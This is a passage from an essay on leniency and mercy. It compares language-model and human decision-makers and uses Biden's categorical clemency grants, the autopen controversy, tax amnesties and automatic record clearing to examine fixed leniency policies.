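They argue that language models can only use correlation, while a person can combine all three. A model may therefore miss whatever makes the candidate different from people who look the same on paper.

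The argument works best for a decision-maker who meets the person, but many officials decide only from a file, much as a model would. Some of the evidence is also out of date. The paper cites 2023 tests in which models failed to infer that someone could see into a transparent container with a misleading label, and models have improved a great deal since. Kidder and colleagues also acknowledge that empathy can make people excuse too much and tends to favour those who resemble the person judging, as it seemed to among Wu's simulated jurors.

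The paper also makes a separate moral argument, which would still apply if models improved. Trying to see things from someone's point of view takes effort, and making that effort shows respect even if the decision goes against the person. The paper leaves open whether the effort is valuable in itself or only because it helps to uncover good excuses. If it is valuable in itself, a job candidate could object to a model that judged every case correctly, much as she could object to a recruiter who spent ten seconds on her application.

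### Asking a decision-maker to go beyond the criteria

*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports related worries among members of the public. In late 2019 the researchers held five workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States to discuss the use of AI in stroke diagnosis, job applications, credit scoring and policing. Participants expected AI to be fast and consistent but rigid, and many wanted a human to make decisions that called for compassion.

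Woodruff and colleagues use "negotiability" to mean the ability to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the established criteria. In an ordinary appeal, a person claims that the decision was wrong or used inaccurate data, whereas someone who negotiates may admit that the decision was correct and still ask for a different one. One American participant gave the example of a child who falls out of a tree and leaves the family with huge medical bills. A British participant wanted to be able to tell an employer that they met only some of the criteria but would learn the rest within a month.

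These requests are close to pleas for mercy, but negotiability also covers favours that are harder to defend. Another American described an Old West bank manager who lends money to a man because he knows the family, a practice that doesn't help an equally deserving stranger. Participants also valued being able to try again with someone else. One had phoned a credit card company at 11:00 and at 1:00 and received different answers. A German participant feared that if every employer used the same AI, even a thousand applications would all be rejected. A second chance is useful if the first official was unreasonable, but it also favours people who have the time and confidence to keep calling.

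The participants were thinking of the AI of 2019, much of which sorted people by fixed inputs. A current language model can read a plea its designers never expected, so it can offer the first part of negotiability if the organisation using it lets the plea affect the decision. It is less clear that it can offer a second opinion. GPT-4o changed its decision in 24 of 100 repeated runs, so an applicant who kept resubmitting the same plea might eventually succeed, but only because of randomness in the output. Posner dislikes leaving even close cases to this kind of chance. In the lecture that University of Chicago Law School reported, he said he would rather have a person toss the coin, because others could then dispute the result. People can argue with a judge, but the judges in the war-crimes experiment made this difficult, because none of them mentioned the sympathy that had apparently influenced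 their decisions.

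## What changes when leniency becomes a fixed policy

Under a fixed policy, the person who phoned the credit card company would have got the same answer at 11:00 and at 1:00. Human offices ran such policies long before computers, so some complaints about automated leniency may have little to do with machines. The clemency that President Joe Biden granted in his last weeks in office helps separate complaints about fixed policies from complaints about machines. He spared thousands of people because they belonged to a category, and the only machine that drew complaints was the autopen used for signatures.

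### Biden's commutations by category

Biden's early grants were more individual. He commuted 75 sentences in April 2022, according to the White House's *President Biden Announces Clemency for Nearly 1500 Americans* (2024). The Justice Department's *Clemency Recipient List* gives each person's terms. Sergio Acosta of Alabama, for instance, had received 97 months for a methamphetamine conspiracy. Biden's order set that sentence to end on 26 April 2023, let Acosta serve the time until then at home, and kept his five years of supervised release.

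The grants at the end of the term were much larger. On 12 December 2024, Biden commuted the sentences of 1,499 people living at home under the CARES Act, a 2020 pandemic law. The Washington Times (2024) describes them as medically vulnerable people, convicted of nonviolent crimes, whom the Bureau of Prisons had moved to house arrest. On 23 December, he changed 37 of the 40 federal death sentences to life without parole. On 17 January 2025, three days before leaving office, he shortened the sentences of 2,490 drug offenders. Axios' *Biden officials raised concerns with how he issued pardons, used autopen* (2025) calls this the most commutations by any president in one day. It puts his total at 4,245 people, with more than 95 per cent of the grants in the last three and a half months.

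The 1,499 people in the first of these groups had house arrest in common, an easily checked fact that served as a proxy for a reason that was harder to check. Raw Story's *White House didn't consider specifics of 'kids-for-cash' judge in mass clemency* quotes Biden speaking of mercy for people who had "demonstrated remorse and rehabilitation", but someone can obey the terms of house arrest for four years without regretting anything.

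The case for clemency for the drug offenders rested on equity, because they were serving far longer sentences than they would receive today (Biden, 2025, *Statement on Pardons and Commutations*). Obama's clemency initiative had also relied on this disparity. The Supreme Court has since ruled in *Rutherford* that judges may not consider it.

The death-row grants came from opposition to the death penalty and covered everyone facing it except three men, who had carried out the attacks on a Pittsburgh synagogue, a Black church in Charleston and the Boston Marathon.

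### Whom the categories let in and left out

The best-known person in the December group was Michael Conahan, a former Pennsylvania judge. In the "kids for cash" scandal, he and another judge took money and sent children to private detention centres. Josh Shapiro, the state's governor and a Democrat like Biden, criticised the commutation and spoke of the harm to families. According to Raw Story, a news report found that the White House had not considered the specifics of Conahan's case. The policy didn't require it to, because the test was whether a person was at home under the CARES Act, and Conahan was.

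Above the Law's *Biden Commutes Scumbag Former Judge's Sentence* (2024) offers no sympathy for Conahan but defends clemency for people in home confinement as a group. The Bureau of Prisons had moved more than 36,000 people home during the pandemic, and returning those still serving their sentences to prison would have been extremely difficult logistically. A former acting head of the bureau had recommended clemency for the group as an easy decision for the president.

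A narrower category would have harmed other people. FAMM, a group that campaigns against excessive sentences, had objected to a reported plan to help people serving sentences at home only if their crimes involved drugs. It gave the example of Cheryl Johnson, who had served seven years for a different kind of crime and was raising three children aged 12 to 18. Limiting the December grants to drug crimes would have excluded Conahan, but also everyone in Johnson's position. An exception for corrupt officials would have excluded Conahan without excluding Johnson, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

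The day after the January grants, Bradley Weinsheimer, a senior ethics lawyer at the Justice Department, wrote that calling the recipients nonviolent was "untrue, or at least misleading". One of them had killed a woman and her two-year-old daughter after the woman threatened to expose his drug dealing, and had pleaded guilty to charges related to murder. The department had marked him as "problematic", but Biden commuted his sentence.

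Biden's statement referred to people convicted of nonviolent drug offences, a category based on the crime and not the person's history. A man who once killed someone can be serving time for a nonviolent drug offence. Obama's criteria had dealt with this by listing "no history of violence" as a separate condition. Staff who checked only the current offence would find such a man eligible, and so would a program reading the same entry.

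Connecticut officials made a similar complaint about Adrian Peeler, whom a local newspaper called an accused killer. Connecticut Public's *Adrian Peeler's clemency, Jan. 6 pardons raise concerns in CT, DC* (2025) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal said it was a "mystery" how Peeler's commutation had reached Biden's desk. The mayor of Bridgeport called the commutation a terrible miscarriage of justice.

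Even a category as simple as "on federal death row" included a case in which the effect of commutation was unclear. Thomas Sanders had killed a woman and then kidnapped and killed her 12-year-old daughter. A jury had voted for death on two counts, and his appeal was still pending when Biden commuted both sentences. One of the counts allowed any term of years as well as life or death, so if Sanders had won his challenge to that death sentence, he might have argued for something shorter than life. The Fifth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court that heard his case, found it unclear whether the commutation had made his sentencing arguments moot, so it considered and rejected them. It also threw out his conviction on the count that allowed a shorter sentence, for other reasons.

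Sanders then asked the Supreme Court to erase the sentencing part of that ruling. The government's lawyers opposed him in April 2026, pointing out in the *Brief for the United States in Opposition* that he had not identified any other prisoner in a comparable situation (Sauer, Duva and Lieberman, 2026). A drafter who wrote one sentence for 37 men could easily miss a problem that affected one of them.

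Two of the 37 did not want their sentences commuted. Straight Arrow News' *Two federal inmates reject Biden's commutation of their death sentences* reports that Shannon Agofsky expected to lose the extra legal help death-row prisoners get with their appeals, while Len Davis maintained that the court had never had jurisdiction to try him. Davis asked a judge to block his commutation a week after Biden granted it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Dismissing Action* ended that attempt, and a 1927 Supreme Court decision already allowed a president to grant clemency without the prisoner's consent. If officials had asked each man first, they would have learned of the objections, but Biden could still have overruled them.

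### Consideration of the individual

Weinsheimer mainly complained about procedure. He said the White House had refused repeated requests to let the Justice Department vet the names properly, and he had no idea whether Biden knew about the violent histories. Liz Oyer, who ran the department's pardon office, objected that White House lawyers had asked officials not to seek the views of murder victims' families if they hadn't already done so. Those cases included ten prisoners on death row who had never applied for clemency. *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, 2026) describes how, after the announcements, officials tried to interpret and correct grants that had not gone through Oyer's office.

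Considering each case individually takes time, as the same White House had found. Vice President Kamala Harris had asked to review petitioners one by one before their cases went to Biden, and she questioned the lawyers in detail. The Washington Examiner's *Biden's team wanted him to sign pardons by hand, not autopen* quotes a February 2024 memo that described "significant, unexpected delays". If one official had spent an hour on each of the 2,490 drug cases, the work would have taken more than a year of 40-hour weeks.

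Granting clemency to one person at a time also doesn't guarantee that anyone considers the person. Fortune (2025) reports that President Donald Trump pardoned Changpeng Zhao, a cryptocurrency billionaire, in October 2025 and then said in an interview that he didn't know who Zhao was. Trump explained the pardon by calling the case a "witch hunt" under Biden. That is a view about a class of prosecutions, and he could have held it without reading Zhao's file.

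People who don't receive leniency may have the best complaint about a lack of individual attention. Someone like Johnson, whom a category leaves out, has reason to ask why nobody looked at her case, and so does a victim's family that nobody consulted. By contrast, Biden did not wrong Sanders by sparing him without studying his crimes.

American law reflects part of this difference. After Trump returned to office, his administration decided to send 20 of the 37 spared men to the federal "Supermax" prison in Colorado. In February 2026 Judge Timothy Kelly, a Trump appointee, temporarily blocked the transfers because they probably violated the prisoners' right to due process. The Washington Times (2026) reports that officials were supposed to assess each man individually, and that Kelly thought an order Trump signed on his first day had tainted the decisions. PBS News' *Trump administration can't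 move former death row inmates to Supermax prison* (2026) describes the ruling, in which Kelly warned that officials may not use a "sham" process. A president can therefore spare 37 people without reviewing their individual cases, but officials must assess each person before treating him more harshly.

### Who exercised the clemency

An autopen is a machine that reproduces a person's signature with a real pen. At the start of Biden's term, his staff secretary advised that pardon letters should carry his original signature, as they had under Obama. By January 2025 the White House was using the autopen for many clemency documents, including pardons for five members of Biden's family.

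Biden said in July 2025 that he had personally made every clemency decision. He and his aides also told the New York Times that some decisions about large batches were based on broad categories rather than a review of each person. *Trump doubles down on autopen claims* (Oppenheim, 2025) quotes him as saying that his decisions included "the categories, when we set this up to begin with." Biden said he had used the autopen because so many people were involved. Axios found this hard to reconcile with records showing that he needed to sign only a few documents for each large group.

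The emails from those weeks show that officials were unsure what Biden had approved. On 16 January, Stef Feldman, whose office controlled the autopen, was asked to use it for commutations in crack cocaine cases. She replied that she would need confirmation that Biden had signed off on the specific documents. Senator Cruz's office released a letter quoting another official, who wrote that the president "doesn't review the warrants" and asked how to answer questions about whether he had approved them. At 10:31 on Biden's last night in office, an aide wrote and sent the order to use the autopen for the family pardons from the email account of Jeff Zients, the chief of staff. Someone close to Zients said he had given permission. Delegation can therefore be extensive even when a president pardons his own relatives.

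Critics disagree about what was wrong. The Blaze's *Biden freed killers with a pen he didn't even hold* objects that Biden set the categories while his staff picked the names. A Daily Caller News Foundation commentary concedes that an autopen signature alone would probably not invalidate a pardon, and focuses instead on whether Biden knowingly authorised each one. That is the better question, and the answer depends on how much judgement the category left to other people.

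When a criterion requires no judgment, the person applying it is in the same position as the clerk who checked dates under Carter's proclamation. Biden could intend to spare everyone on CARES Act home confinement without knowing their names, much as a lender can intend to spare any debtor who falls behind. He granted those commutations, including Conahan's, even if seeing Conahan's name would have dismayed him. The word "nonviolent" did require judgment, because someone had to decide whether it referred to the offence or the offender. If Biden never settled that, the officials who settled it shared in the decision about many prisoners.

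A third possibility is that a name reached the list by mistake and fitted no category Biden had approved. It is hard to see whose mercy that person received. The case would resemble that of Joseph Pintarich, who received a letter from the Australian tax office announcing a remission that no official had decided on. One large difference is that the tax official denied making the decision, whereas Biden says he made all of his.

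### The legal dispute

On 2 December 2025 Trump declared that every document signed with Biden's autopen, including pardons and commutations, was void. Legal scholars interviewed for *No, Donald Trump can't unilaterally revoke Biden 'autopen' pardons* (Jacobson, 2025) thought he had no such power. A federal court wrote in 1869 that nobody can revoke a completed pardon. The law professor Brian Kalt said that if the government prosecuted or rearrested someone Biden had pardoned, it would have to prove that Biden had not authorised the pardon.

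The signature on a pardon matters little in law. The Constitution requires a president to sign a bill he approves but mentions no signature for a pardon (analysis in Reason, 2025). PolitiFact's *Are Biden pardons void because he used an autopen* cites a 1929 government memo that accepted a facsimile signature on the document given to a pardoned man, and a 2024 appeals court ruling that a commutation need not be in writing.

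Republicans on the House Oversight Committee took the opposite approach to proof. Their October 2025 report treats any action taken by autopen as void unless there is evidence that Biden decided on it. The committee's chair, James Comer, called actions that staff had performed and signed by autopen "null and void" in *Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency* (House Oversight Committee, 2025). The committee offered no concrete case of anyone adopting a policy without Biden's knowledge, according to the Associated Press story *Biden use of autopen sent to the Justice Department* (Salina Post, 2025). The committee's rule would put the burden of proof on prisoners, who have no access to White House emails.

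Prosecutors in Washington opened a criminal investigation. *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed* cites a source who told CBS News that they dropped it because they could find no legal basis for a case. In March 2026 a senior Justice Department official contradicted this, saying that investigators were still reviewing the clemency grants but that Biden was unlikely to face charges (Wehner and Spunt, 2026, *DOJ continues Biden autopen probe*). A month later the department's lawyers told the Supreme Court that Sanders's death sentences had become life sentences. They did not mention the autopen or suggest that the commutation was invalid.

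Judge Andrew Oldham raised a deeper objection in Sanders's appeal, in an opinion no other judge joined. He argued that the founders gave presidents the pardon power mainly to do justice to people who were legally or morally innocent and to serve the public interest, for example by calming a rebellion or obtaining an accomplice's testimony. He could not see how sparing Sanders served either purpose. Oldham also cited an old English rule that a pardon was void if the king had been deceived or misinformed. Balls and Strikes, a website that comments critically on the courts, answers that in *Ex parte Garland* (1866) the Supreme Court described the president's power as "unlimited" except in cases of impeachment.

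Oldham looks for a reason in Sanders's own case, but a reason for sparing a whole category need not concern any one member of it. Opponents of capital punishment had urged Biden to act because Trump had resumed federal executions in his first term and was about to return to office. Someone can reject that reason and still accept that Biden had one. The rule about a deceived king would do more damage if American courts adopted it. An office that uses a database to spare thousands of people will get some facts wrong, and any recipient might then lose his commutation through an error he did not make and could not have noticed.

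Oldham's opinion also cites a more useful medieval rule. In 1389 Parliament made pardons for treason, murder or rape invalid unless they specified the offence. According to the jurist Edward Coke, Parliament could not imagine that the king would pardon an aggravated murder if he had to name it. A modern office could require every warrant to state the worst thing in the recipient's record, with a named person's approval beside it. The man who killed the mother and daughter might still have received his commutation, but someone would have had to approve a page describing what he did. Software can produce such pages for 2,490 people in minutes, but a person would still have to read them.

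### Planning around leniency

Biden's clemency covered crimes committed years earlier, and he announced the categories and the grants together, so nobody could have committed a crime in order to qualify. The worry is that people will plan around the clemency they expect next time. A joint statement about Trump's pardons for the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 warned that failing to hold people accountable for attacks on police officers could embolden others. Connecticut Public quoted the statement, which did not measure this effect.

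Tax amnesties show more clearly how expectations build up. In an amnesty, a government lets people who have hidden income come forward and pay on easy terms for a limited time. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone owes $1,000. If he conceals it, he has a 30 per cent chance of being caught and paying $4,000, so concealment costs him $1,200 on average and he does better to pay. Now suppose he thinks that, with probability *a*, the government will announce an amnesty before it catches anyone and will accept $800 in full settlement. The expected cost of concealing the income becomes

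800*a* + 1,200(1 − *a*),

which is less than $1,000 once *a* is above one half. An amnesty that nobody foresaw leaves honest people's choices as they were. A government that has held one every few years may have taught them to wait.

In laboratory experiments, the economist James Alm and his colleagues found that tax compliance tended to fall after an amnesty, though stricter enforcement afterwards could offset this. Hari Luitel and Russell Sobel found that when American states repeated their tax amnesties, the later ones brought in less money. No statute promised taxpayers in those states another amnesty, but they could come to expect one from the pattern alone. A series of discretionary decisions can therefore be as easy to exploit as a written rule.

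Antitrust law deliberately uses predictable leniency to encourage companies to confess. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has automatically spared the first company to report its own part in a cartel, provided that the company meets certain conditions and no investigation has begun. Prosecutors previously had more discretion to refuse leniency, and few companies took the risk of confessing. Applications rose sharply after the change. The increase can't be attributed to automatic leniency alone, because the department also began to protect cooperating employees and to allow leniency after an investigation had started.

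The tax amnesty and the antitrust leniency policy are both public, but the amnesty weakens the law by rewarding taxpayers for waiting, while the antitrust policy helps to enforce it. Only the first company in a cartel to confess escapes punishment, so one that waits may find that its partner has already gone to the prosecutors. Few people would call this mercy, since the department is exchanging leniency for evidence. Publicity lets people plan around leniency, and the terms determine whether their plans do harm. A published rule of leniency for the dying would change few people's behavior, because falling gravely ill is usually not something people plan.

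### Entitlement

Publishing a category also lets people argue over who falls within it. On his first day back in office, Trump pardoned more than 1,500 people charged over the Capitol riot. His proclamation covered certain offences relating to events "at or near" the Capitol on 6 January. Brian Cole Jr., whom prosecutors accuse of planting pipe bombs in Washington, was not under arrest at the time. His lawyers later argued that the pardon covered him because his alleged actions were connected to the riot. Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Suspected DC pipe bomber ineligible for Jan. 6 pardon* that a judge rejected the argument in July 2026.

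Cole could bring this claim only because Trump had pardoned people by description rather than by name. Sharanda Jones was left out of two rounds of Obama's clemency despite apparently meeting his criteria, but she couldn't go to court because the criteria weren't binding. Philosophers who see mercy as a gift will count Cole's claim as a loss, since a person who sues for leniency is demanding what he is owed. Perry's doubts about begging for grace suggest it is a gain. A prisoner who can cite a rule doesn't have to flatter anyone, and if he doesn't qualify, a judge has to tell him why.

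Expectations can also arise without a rule. According to FAMM, people whom the bureau sent home during the pandemic were not told that they might have to go back. They found work and looked after their children as if they were home for good. The CARES Act gave them no right to stay, but sending them back after several years would have been harsher than never releasing them. By the time Biden acted, their expectation of staying home was itself a reason for leniency.

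### Reach, equal treatment and favouritism

The main advantage of a fixed policy is that people don't have to ask for leniency. The legal scholars J. J. Prescott and Sonja Starr studied expungement in Michigan, where people with old convictions could petition a judge to clear their records. Only a small fraction of those who qualified had their records cleared within several years, even though people who did earned more afterwards and rarely offended again. Most of the others had never applied, perhaps because they didn't know they could, or because the process took time and money.

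Several states, beginning with Pennsylvania, have since made some record clearing automatic. Computers search the court files and seal those that meet the legal conditions, without requiring anyone to apply. Pennsylvania's system reached far more people in its first year than petitions could have. But such a system depends on complete files. If a clerk failed to record how a case ended twenty years ago, the program may skip a person who qualifies, and that person may not notice because they never applied.

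Petitions favour people who can find a lawyer or a friend in high office. In 2011 the news organisation ProPublica reported that white applicants for presidential pardons had been much more likely to succeed than minority applicants, even after accounting for their crimes and sentences. The officials who reviewed the petitions were supposed to weigh factors such as remorse and standing in the community, and such loose criteria leave plenty of room for bias.

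More recent complaints concern money. Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the Justice Department about Trump's commutation for a man named Gentile. Federal prosecutors had reportedly investigated the commutation because of payments that may have exceeded $2.5 million, and reportedly closed the case after a senior official in Washington raised concerns about it. The allegations remain unproven. Selling a single grant is much harder when clemency is granted by category, because changing the terms for one buyer means changing them for everyone else in the category.

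Categories don't prevent favouritism between groups. Trump had issued about 220 individual pardons in his second term before he signed another 63 pardons and commutations on 3 December 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Trump signs 63 pardons and commutations*). His one blanket pardon covered five times as many people as all of these combined, and they were his supporters. Biden's motives were also mixed. Someone familiar with the process told Axios that there was "a mad dash to find groups of people" to pardon after he was criticised for pardoning his son Hunter on 1 December 2024. People within each of those groups still received equal treatment.

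A category can also be fair to individuals in another sense. According to the White House's *President Biden Commutes the Sentences of 37 Individuals on Death Row* (2024), Biden was the first president to issue categorical pardons for simple possession of marijuana, and for former service members convicted over private conduct because of their sexual orientation. For the second group, the injustice lay in the law itself and was the same for everyone, so asking each veteran to describe his remorse and good character would have been insulting.

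### Publicity, fixity and automation

The tax agency that waives penalties for people who have been in hospital could have its officers apply the rule by hand and tell nobody about it. Taxpayers then couldn't plan around the rule or claim a waiver. If the agency published the rule, they could do both, whether an officer or a program applied it. Planning depends on predictability, so repeated amnesties can encourage it even without a rule. Taxpayers are entitled to a waiver only if the agency has also bound itself to follow what it published.

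Fixed rules lead to wrong outcomes in unforeseen cases, even when the rule is secret and only humans apply it. The mother searching for her missing son is penalized because the rule has no exception that covers her, and Conahan went free because Biden's category didn't allow for objections to him. Fixed policies also cause the lack of individual consideration, at least where the office does what its policy requires. A machine can avoid both problems if its designers give it an open exception and it can read what people write.

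Automation adds a smaller but real problem. Biden's policy was as rigid as many programs, yet people still resisted it. Weinsheimer wrote his memo, Oyer apologised to prosecutors around the country, and Feldman would not start the autopen until someone confirmed what the president had approved. None of them stopped the January grants, but their emails are how anyone outside the White House knows what went wrong. A program applying the same criterion would have printed 2,490 warrants without any objection. Designers can add a check that flags a killing in a prisoner's record, as the Justice Department did by hand, but they have to think of it first, whereas Weinsheimer could object to something nobody had asked him to look for.

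Automation could also have settled part of the later quarrel. House Republicans complained that the White House's records were too poor to show who had made a given decision. A program would normally keep the text of the criterion, the date Biden approved it and the entry that qualified each prisoner. Investigators could then have seen whether "nonviolent" described the offence or the offender, though they would still have had to find out whether Biden understood it that way.
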